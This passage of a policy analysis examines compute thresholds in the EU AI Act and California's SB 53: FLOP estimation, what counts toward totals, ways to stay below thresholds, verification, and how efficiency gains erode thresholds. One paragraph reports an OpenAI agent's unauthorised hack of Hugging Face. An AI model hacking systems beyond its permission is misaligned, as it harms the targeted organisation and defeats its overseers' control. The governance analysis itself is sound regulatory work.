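The Act is less clear about a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that turns out to be as capable as the most advanced models. Under Article 51(1), its capabilities put it in the systemic-risk class without a decision by the Commission. Read literally, Article 52 then requires its provider to notify the Commission. But under the Commission's guidelines, a provider has to notify only if its model crosses the compute threshold or if it makes a large enough modification to a systemic-risk model, at least until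 the Commission adopts further benchmarks. The provider would probably wait to see whether the Commission designated the model.

### Two presumptions that work in opposite directions

The presumption attached to compute resembles the presumption of conformity in form, but a provider would much rather have the latter.

| | Presumption of conformity | Presumption of high-impact capabilities |
|---|---|---|
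| How it arises | The provider follows a cited standard | The provider trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP |
| What it concerns | Whether the provider has met a duty | Whether the model belongs in the class that has the duty |
| Who must disprove it | The authority | The provider |
| Available for general-purpose models | Not yet, because no standard exists | Since August 2025 |

A company whose model was trained with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP has to rebut the presumption that the model poses systemic risk if it wants to avoid the duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act. If it fails, there is no standard it can follow to be presumed compliant with those duties.

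The company also has more choice about the presumption that comes from following a standard, because it can comply in other ways. It can avoid the presumption about capabilities only by using less compute.

### Why legislators chose compute

Regulators want to know about a dangerous model before its developer releases it, and preferably before it is trained. Heim and Koessler argue that this rules out most alternatives to training compute as a trigger. A regulator can't test a model's capabilities before it is trained or count its users before it is released, but a developer can estimate training compute in advance. The estimate is a single number that is easy to calculate, and the company that rents out the chips could check it without seeing the developer's secrets.

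Compute is also hard to reduce without making the model worse. Researchers have found scaling laws, under which a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as its training compute grows. A developer that cut compute to stay below a threshold without changing its methods would normally get a less capable, and so less risky, model. This argument is weaker near the threshold. Cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP would avoid the presumption, but using a quarter less compute would probably make little difference to the model's capabilities.

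Because chips are expensive, a high threshold also spares most small companies. California and New York added a revenue test, evidently because they didn't think the threshold was enough. Article 51 has no revenue test, so a small European company that paid for a training run above 10^25 FLOP would have the same duties as Google.

Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds only as a first filter. Compute is a crude guide to what a model can do and an even cruder one to the harm it could cause. When a model crosses the threshold, the regulator should therefore take notice and the developer should have to investigate the risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Regulators could require some precautions immediately, but should be able to drop them if they prove unnecessary.

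The AI Act mostly meets this condition, as Heim and Koessler also concluded. Notification, testing and risk assessment are all ways to find out more about a model. The exception is the duty to protect the model against theft, a safeguard that applies before anyone has found a danger, but a provider can avoid this duty if its argument under Article 52 succeeds.

Under California's SB 53, large developers choose safeguards by testing models against their own capability thresholds, so training compute mainly determines who has to write a framework. But the law's definition of a frontier model includes a threshold of 10^26 operations, and there is no procedure for exempting a harmless model above that threshold or designating a dangerous one below it. This makes California's rule easier to apply than the EU's, while the EU is better able to correct mistakes in individual cases.

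### Has the EU changed its threshold?

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the 10^25 threshold or formally proposed changing it. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Legislators did not change the threshold in the Omnibus, and it was still 10^25 in the official text of 27 July 2026.

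The Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its 2026 priorities in an internal note seen by the news service MLex, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It had moved other items down the list, including the criteria for systemic risk. By April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Tens of models were expected to pass the 10^25 threshold in the following months.

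If the threshold stays where it is, providers and the AI Office will have more work as the number of models grows. Each provider whose model is above the threshold but well behind the most advanced models must make its own case for an exception, and the AI Office must examine every case. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would spare most of these providers that work and match the American laws. The Commission could still designate any model below the new threshold that worried it, but it would have to find those models without automatic notifications.

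However, there are reasons to lower the threshold as well as to raise it. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Falling costs are a reason to raise it, because smaller companies can then afford enough compute to reach a fixed threshold. Evidence that models above the current threshold pose little risk is also a reason to raise it.

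A delegated act also takes time, because Parliament and the Council have three months to object. The Commission can change the 10^23 figure and the one-third rule more easily, by revising its guidelines.

In California, only the legislature can change the compute threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. According to AGORA's text of the law, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify this.

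## Can training compute be counted without an agreed measurement standard?

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the chips that trained it. Either method gives a usable figure for an ordinary training run. Deciding which computation to include is harder, and that choice can put the same model on either side of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

### Two ways to estimate the total

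A language model learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the first formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

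The second formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. If the company used 16,000 chips with a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second for 11.5 days at 40% utilisation, the total again comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

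The first formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage. This computation grows with the length of the passage, but omitting it rarely changes the total much. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) tested the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

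The accuracy of the second formula depends on the figure for utilisation, which is typically between 20% and 60% for language models. Someone who knew the company's chips and dates but not its utilisation could estimate the total at anywhere from 3.1 to 9.4 × 10^24.

For 23 models with enough published information, the two methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend that providers report both figures and that the regulator average them. The main text of their study uses the geometric mean, but its annex uses the harmonic mean, which is always a little lower. If the two methods gave 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be 1.01 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean 9.9 × 10^24, so the choice of average could decide whether a company had to notify the Commission.

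### A margin of 30%

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method, provided that they judge the estimate to be accurate to within 30%. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers may have to make the estimate before training is complete.

With that margin, a reported total of 1.2 × 10^25 could mean a true total anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25. Any estimate between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^25 (1 ÷ 1.3 and 1 ÷ 0.7) leaves it unclear whether the true total exceeds the threshold, because 70% of the estimate is below the threshold and 130% is above it.

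The margin applies to the estimate and doesn't change the threshold. A company might honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later find that it used 1.1 × 10^25. Its estimate was accurate enough under the guidelines, but the legal presumption depends on the amount it actually used. The Commission would probably not fine the company for notifying late, but could expect it to meet the duties from then on.

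### Deciding what to count

Now suppose that another model, with 400 billion parameters, generated 5 trillion of the company's 15 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, because the model isn't being trained. Generating this synthetic data adds 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12), or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which raises the total from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25. The finished model is the same either way, but the company crosses the threshold only if the compute used to generate the synthetic data counts.

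Under the Commission's guidelines, compute used to generate synthetic data counts, because recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the total. Providers must also count the compute used for text they generated and threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and the compute for all 100 counts. If the company with 5 trillion synthetic tokens had been equally selective, it would have generated 50 trillion. That would have taken 4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times as much as training the model.

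Synthetic data that anyone can access doesn't count toward the total, since developers may not be able to distinguish it from other public text. The company could publish its 5 trillion tokens and bring its total back to 6.3 × 10^24. Few companies would give rivals such an expensive dataset just to avoid some duties, but one that already planned to publish the data would benefit.

Erben and colleagues recommended not counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They argued that such data resembles any other dataset, because its owner can use it to train many models, and that an auditor can't reliably tell which text is synthetic or how much compute went into producing it. They also warned against treating companies that make their own data differently from those that buy it. The Commission's rule avoids this in principle by counting private data whoever generated it, but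 a buyer may not know how much compute the seller used. Erben and colleagues acknowledged that recital 111 supports counting synthetic data, and the Commission's position fits the wording of the law better.

The same company needs a different total for the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23, which helps to identify general-purpose models. That total includes only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters, so it excludes the computation used to generate synthetic data.

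Two other proposals are at opposite ends of the debate. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends several exclusions from the count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) says developers should count everything they spend on the way to the final system, except free public resources and work that only reduces risks to society.

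| Item | European Commission's guidelines | A different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Count its generation, including discarded samples, unless the data is public | Erben and colleagues: leave it out if it is reusable |
| Reinforcement learning | Count it under the general rules, but not the training of reward models | Casper and colleagues: count the helper models too |
| Discarded runs | Leave out failed experiments and exploratory research | Casper and colleagues: count them |
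| Distillation | Leave out the training of the teacher model | Casper and colleagues: count it |
| Merged models | Count the training of all the weights that go in | Erben and colleagues: for some combinations, count only the largest model |
| Models that use part of their parameters for each token | Count the operations actually performed | None of the others disagrees |
| Recomputed operations | Leave them out | Casper and colleagues: count them |
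| Integer arithmetic | No explicit rule | Frontier Model Forum: count it like floating-point arithmetic |

### Reinforcement learning and discarded runs

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Generating the attempts can take far more computation than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

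The Commission's guidelines have no separate rule for reinforcement learning. Their general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning are also a kind of private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them should count even if training discards most of them. Compute used to train reward models, which grade the attempts, is exempt. The exemption doesn't mention the compute used to run reward models, which can be considerable when they are large. That compute should probably count under the general rule, but a provider could argue otherwise.

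These details mattered less when legislators drafted the Act. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from a large dataset, then made up 90 to 99% of training compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 80% for DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons before it answers. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would stay below the threshold if pre-training made up 95% of the total (9.5 × 10^24), but would cross it if pre-training made up 80% (1.1 × 10^25).

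The Commission excludes failed experiments because they improve the final model only through the lessons people learn from them. The Frontier Model Forum also excludes discarded versions of a model. Suppose the company trains three complete versions of its model, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP each, and releases the best. It could report only that version and stay below the threshold, although it used 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in all. The Commission counts discarded synthetic samples because the developer had to generate all of them to find the best, and the same reasoning seems to apply to the two rejected models. The company could reply that nothing from those models went into the one it released.

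### Distillation and other loopholes

Distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", creates the widest gap between the compute a developer uses and the compute it has to count.

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 400 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and never sells it. The teacher then generates 5 trillion tokens of private text, and the company uses them to train a student model with 70 billion parameters. Generating the text takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training the student takes 2.1 × 10^24. The student's total is 6.1 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If the teacher's training counted, the total would be 3.6 × 10^25.

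Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call such an unreleased teacher an "incognito" model. They estimate that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed for comparable capabilities by up to about tenfold. They suggest either covering every student whose teacher was above the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for students, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

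Casper and colleagues understood the Commission's draft guidelines to count the compute used to train teacher models. The final version expressly excludes it, even if the teacher is an earlier form of the same model. Casper and colleagues also point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 excludes the training of R1, which DeepSeek used as a teacher.

There are still reasons to support the Commission's rule. A developer may use another company's teacher and be unable to find out how much compute it took to train. One teacher can also serve hundreds of students, and if its full 3 × 10^25 FLOP counted toward each of them, even a tiny model for sorting emails would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Erben and colleagues add that nobody can reliably work out what share of a teacher's training contributed to a student's abilities. A narrower rule could count the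 teacher's compute only when the same company trained the teacher and kept it off the market. That would close the incognito route without adding teacher compute to the totals of most other students.

Pistillo and Villalobos also examined fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model. The 2023 US executive order left unclear whether compute used for fine-tuning counted. The EU and California now count it, so a developer can no longer stay below their thresholds by splitting one large run into two stages.

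Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They reason that a model's errors must fall by about 2% before anyone can be confident of a real improvement. Under the scaling law they use, errors are proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a 2% fall takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144 times as much compute. They round the extra 14.4% up to 15%. The choice of method determines whether a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP of original training and 10^24 of fine-tuning crosses the 10^25 threshold. The Commission's method gives a total of 1.05 × 10^25, while theirs gives 9.5 × 10^24.

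A developer can also add new parameters to a trained model and continue training. Pistillo and Villalobos found that this saves 20 to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The EU counts the compute from both stages, but a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP might take half that. No counting rule can correct for this, because the company did use less compute. The same is true when a developer lets a model compute for longer each time it answers a question, because that isn't training.

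### Merged and partly active models

When a developer combines the weights of several trained models into one, the Commission counts the compute used to train those weights. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model, makes two specialised versions with another 2.5 × 10^24 each, and merges them. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 if the base counts once and 1.7 × 10^25 if it counts for each version. The guidelines don't settle this, but counting the base once makes more sense because the company trained it only once. Erben and colleagues also recommend this.

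They would, however, count only the largest existing model when a developer uses several as starting points for the parts of a larger one, because combining models seldom adds abilities in proportion to their compute. With ten existing models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, their rule would give a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, while the Commission's would give 9 × 10^25. They concede that a developer could use their rule to hide compute, though they had seen no evidence of this.

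Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. A model might have 600 billion parameters but use only 40 billion at a time. For 15 trillion training tokens, the first formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters and 5.4 × 10^25 with all of them. The smaller figure is correct, because the chips never perform the other operations. Few dispute this, but an outsider who knows only a model's advertised size could overestimate its compute by a factor of 15.

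### What counts as an operation

To save memory, developers often delete intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. If a developer repeats every prediction step this way, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, which would raise the 70-billion-parameter model's total from 6.3 × 10^24 to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum leave out the repeated work because it doesn't improve the model. Casper and colleagues would count it, since the hardware carries it out and every exclusion gives developers more room to adjust the total. A company that uses the hardware formula must also check whether its utilisation figure includes the repetition.

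Computers store floating-point numbers as a set of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers. Taken literally, "assignment" would include storing a value, which neither formula counts. The definition also leaves out arithmetic on integers, or whole numbers, so a developer that managed to train a model entirely with integers could argue that it had used no floating-point operations.

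California avoided this problem by counting "integer or floating-point operations". The European Commission's guidelines treat all operations equally whatever their floating-point precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one. But they don't mention integers, and guidelines can't change the Act's definition.

This gap is mostly theoretical for now, because developers still train large models mainly with floating-point numbers. Some researchers have built models that replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. For one such design, Erben and colleagues suggest lowering the 6 in the first formula to as little as 0.16, which would reduce the company's 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to about 1.7 × 10^23. However, they derived the 0.16 from energy use rather than the number of operations, which is hard to reconcile with their own advice to count all operations equally, whatever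 the precision.

### Who can check a figure?

The developer knows the most about its training run and has the strongest interest in a low compute total. Its technical documentation must include the compute and time used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission can ask to see this documentation, and could then compare the results of the two formulas with each other and with the energy figure.

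Erben and colleagues suggest that a discrepancy of more than ten times would be evidence that a provider has broken the rules. That test would catch a crude mistake but be of little use near the threshold. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^24 would have understated its compute by a factor of only 2.2, close to the difference possible between two honest estimates. A company trying to deceive the Commission could also adjust all its figures to match.

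A cloud provider that rents out the chips has independent records. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that these firms already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. The company in the example would be billed for about 4.4 million chip-hours. At full speed, its chips could have performed 1.57 × 10^25 operations, so from the bill alone the provider could tell only that the company might have crossed the threshold. With data on how busy the chips were, the provider could get much closer to the true figure of 6.3 × 10^24.

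But a developer can divide its work among several cloud providers, and some of the largest developers own their data centres. Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and they found it unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission access to cloud providers' data. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for records to support their own compute figures.

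Outside researchers such as Epoch AI estimate compute from what companies publish. This works well for open models whose size and number of training tokens are known. For other models, researchers must guess from news about chips or work backwards from test results. If a model performs unusually well for its declared compute, the developer may have lied about the compute or may just be very efficient. Data on hardware use are also limited. Epoch AI's analysis of what drives the growth of training compute had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. Outsiders can often tell that a model is far above the threshold, but they can seldom estimate its compute to within 30%.

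The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a science brief, still identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to verify about AI developers. Most alternatives are worse because even developers struggle to verify what happens inside their models. Researchers have proposed chips that log their own activity for inspectors, but Erben and colleagues concluded that the technology was not yet available. Until it is, an employee who reports a false figure may be the Commission's best source, and the Act extends EU whistleblower protections to such reports.

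Casper and colleagues propose a simpler improvement. Each developer would submit a report listing every activity, its compute and the reason for any exclusion. For the company in the example, one line would show 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for training and another 4 × 10^24 for synthetic data. The Commission could then disagree with the company about what counts and still calculate the total itself. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such reports would take work and would reveal sensitive details of how companies train their models. But the reports would make companies' figures comparable before anyone agreed on a single counting rule.

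### Is a measurement standard on the way?

Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that no standardised method existed for measuring compute across different kinds of model and training. Their study, published by the Joint Research Centre, includes detailed guidance on measurement, but it is outside advice rather than a standard. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked CEN and CENELEC to write a standard. It is unclear whether the international body ISO or the American agency NIST has started work on one.

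The Commission's guidelines are therefore the closest thing the EU has to a standard. They settle most of the disputed items but aren't binding. The Commission could make a method binding without waiting for a standards body, because Article 53(5) of the Act allows it to set calculation methods for the compute figures in providers' documentation.

A standards committee would face the same choices. It could easily fix the formulas, the treatment of recomputed operations and the average to use when two estimates differ. Whether to count a teacher model's training is harder to settle, because the answer determines which companies have to comply. The committee would be deciding part of the law's scope, as it would in choosing a bias measure for recruitment software.

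### Which models does the gap affect?

For many models, the missing standard makes no difference. Under any of the main counting rules, a single training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU threshold, and a small model trained on public text with 5 × 10^23 FLOP is below it.

Even if everyone agrees on what to count, an estimate between about 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP leaves it unclear whether a model exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25. Compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and a developer keeping that pace would pass through this range in about five months. Companies that choose to stay in the range because they specialise in efficient, medium-sized models face the uncertainty for longer. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. If one in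 ten of those were close to it, the Commission would have 10 to 31 doubtful cases.

The choice of what to count also affects much smaller training runs if the developer relied heavily on synthetic data, reinforcement learning or a teacher model, as the company did for its 70-billion-parameter student model. As developers use these methods more, the size of the main training run alone will decide fewer cases.

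The same doubts arise in California and New York, where the threshold is 10^26 operations, and California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer that used 7 × 10^25 operations for training and 4 × 10^25 to generate data would exceed the threshold only if data generation counted. In the EU that model would be far above the threshold either way. California, unlike the EU, has no procedure for exempting a model, so whether the law applied would depend only on the count.

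## Does training compute still identify the models that need oversight?

Even a perfect count of operations would be of little use to California if the models that need oversight stayed below its threshold of 10^26, and some of the most capable models already do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

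*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. This makes the figure close to the total that California's law requires. The EU also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, and it is unclear whether Anthropic did.

Kaplan said "most", so there may be exceptions. In a reply to the forum post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that training Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations. If so, the American threshold still covers the company's strongest models but excludes some that are nearly as strong.

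### Duties on a developer and duties on a model

Some duties under California's law apply to the company as a whole, and others apply model by model. Once a company has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. The company does not have to publish a report for a model below that threshold, even if it has trained larger ones.

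The table shows the result for three imaginary companies, each with revenue above $500 million.

| Largest earlier model | Newest model | California's duties | Status of the newest model in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25, advances the frontier | A safety framework for its frontier models, but no report on the new one | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
| 4 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25, advances the frontier | None | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
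| 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26, well behind the frontier | A safety framework and a report on the new model | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but the company can argue for an exception |

California's law doesn't cover the company in the second row, even though its model is as good as the one in the first row. The company in the third row has a weaker model but the most duties.

Little may change in practice for Anthropic, because it already publishes detailed reports on its models. But it could stop publishing them for its smaller models without breaking California's law.

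A lower compute threshold wouldn't close every gap in California's SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law didn't cover the OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face. One category of reportable incident requires unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, as quoted in Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers*. A hack that injures nobody falls outside that category, however much compute it took to train the model. OpenAI originally opposed the law but has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

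### How fast a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Anthropic's disclosure fits an earlier estimate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put the results of many different tests on a single scale to compare models with no tests in common. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, which means developers need only about a sixth as much compute to reach the same score a year later.

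If a capability takes 10^26 operations today and the compute needed to reach it falls by a factor of six each year, it will take 10^26 ÷ 6^*t* operations after *t* years. The table also shows results for a factor of three, in case six is too high.

| Years from now | Compute needed at sixfold a year | Compute needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
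| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the faster rate, a sixfold drop each year, the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold in about 15 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 6 = 1.29 years). California adopted its threshold of 10^26 operations in September 2025. By December 2026, a developer could match a 10^26 model from that time with about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and the law wouldn't apply to the new model.

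The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is lower but was set earlier. Between July 2024, when the AI Act was published, and December 2026, a sixfold annual efficiency gain compounds to a factor of about 74. Training that took 10^25 FLOP at publication would now take about 1.4 × 10^23, slightly more than the figure the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. With a threefold annual gain, it would take about 7 × 10^23.

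These are extrapolations from an average. Some improvements work only in very large training runs, and a developer without access to the best methods will need more compute than the average suggests.

Whether the EU's threshold still catches dangerous models also depends on where the danger begins. Suppose legislators were very cautious in 2024, and a model only became seriously dangerous at a level of capability that then took 10^27 FLOP to reach. At the sixfold rate, a developer could now reach that level with about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would still barely catch the model. If the dangerous level took only 10^26 FLOP in 2024, the threshold would already miss models that had reached it. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs between biological weapons and hacking.

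The problem also extends to proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for these agreements, because a dangerous model might soon need only a cluster small enough to escape notice. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26.

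### Capability that the total doesn't show

Even models from the same period can gain very different amounts from their compute. Kaplan's evidence concerns pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

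Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. That 22-point difference is more than twice Anthropic's gain between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored only 137. It probably also took more compute to pretrain, since OpenAI described it as its largest model at release.

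This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than against a limit on pretraining, because the EU and California both count reinforcement learning toward the total, and OpenAI hasn't published the totals for these models. But it suggests that an operation spent on reinforcement learning can add much more capability than one spent on pretraining, while the law counts them equally.

Distillation has a similar effect. The earlier student model, with a total of 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP, may perform more like its 3 × 10^25 FLOP teacher than like other models its size.

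Compute spent when people use a model doesn't count towards the training threshold. If a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, a user who runs it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). With 300 runs, the chance is 95%. For a model with 100 billion active parameters that uses 10,000 tokens per attempt, the 100 runs take about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, or one fifty-millionth of the EU's threshold. Repeated attempts help most where success is easy to recognise, as it usually is in hacking.

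### Too many models above the threshold

A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 such models for the end of 2028, which would require growth of roughly 40% to 95% a year from the June 2025 count. They also forecast 45 to 148 models above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

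California's law raised the same worry soon after it passed. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, warned that advances in computing and continued investment could push more models over the threshold and bring more developers under the law.

Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to treat these counts with some care. Epoch AI and the forecasters rely largely on outside estimates of compute, which have typically been too high for Claude. Some models on the list may therefore be below the threshold, and the forecast for 10^26 looks particularly doubtful if leading developers are improving their models through better algorithms instead of larger training runs.

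A threshold can therefore be too high for one purpose and too low for another. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 might have needed about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP with the methods of mid-2024. It would be far more capable than any model legislators had seen when they passed the AI Act. But it may be well behind the leading models by then, in which case the company can ask for an exception. If the model can help an amateur make a weapon, that danger remains even when a rival has a more capable model.

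Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but each developer would need to know how much compute another developer used for the largest run, which is usually secret. Models whose capabilities had once caused concern would also fall below the threshold as it rose.

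### A cheap filter has to be updated

Critics predicted much of this. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. She pointed out that the small model Llama 3 8B outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B. Meta released Llama 3 8B seven months after Falcon 180B came out and, by the usual formula, trained it with about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of what Falcon took. Hooker recommended thresholds that change with the field, combined with other measures of risk.

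Supporters such as Heim and Koessler want to use training compute only as a first filter. The filter can still work if it flags many harmless models, as long as ruling them out takes little effort. But it must miss few dangerous ones, and someone must update it.

Nobody knows how many dangerous models the thresholds miss, because developers below them generally don't have to report anything. Still, the EU's filter seems to work better than California's, because a frontier model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU threshold and the Commission can designate models below it. If Anthropic's efficient models used much less compute than that, the Commission may need this power sooner than it expected.

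California's training-compute threshold no longer covers all the models legislators intended it to. Under the law's review clause, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the definition of a frontier model should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Anthropic has disclosed that some frontier models fall outside that definition.

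The state is also slow to update the figure. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators replaced this power with annual recommendations from the department. If the department proposes a change by January 2027 and legislators pass it that year, the new figure would probably apply from January 2028. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, matching a 10^26 model from September 2025 would by then take less than a fiftieth of the original compute.

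Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would be a sensible start. The revenue test would still exempt smaller companies from the framework duty, and developers could prepare one compute figure for California and the EU, although the two jurisdictions count slightly different things.

### What the alternatives would have to measure

The table compares the main triggers, using two of the criteria that California's department must consider in its yearly review.

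| Trigger | What a standard would have to settle | Can the developer know before training? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Which computation to count | Yes, roughly | Partly, from chip and cloud records |
| Revenue | Very little, because accounting rules exist | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts |
| Research spending | Which spending counts as AI research | Yes, roughly | Mostly, from audited accounts |
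| Capability tests | Tasks, tools, number of attempts, safeguards and pass mark | Only by forecasting | Only with access to the model |
| Effective compute | Which computation to count, and how to measure efficiency | Only by forecasting | Hardly |
| Perplexity | The text, the unit and the version of the model | Only by forecasting | Only with access to the model before reinforcement learning |

Only the tests based on a company's finances clearly need an easier standard than compute does.

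**Revenue and research spending.** A financial test identifies companies, so it can't be used to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. It also misses well-funded start-ups that sell nothing yet. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, is meant to avoid this by listing several signs of scale, including a valuation above $10 billion, $1 billion raised for AI, $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than 500 AI employees, and training compute above 10^26.

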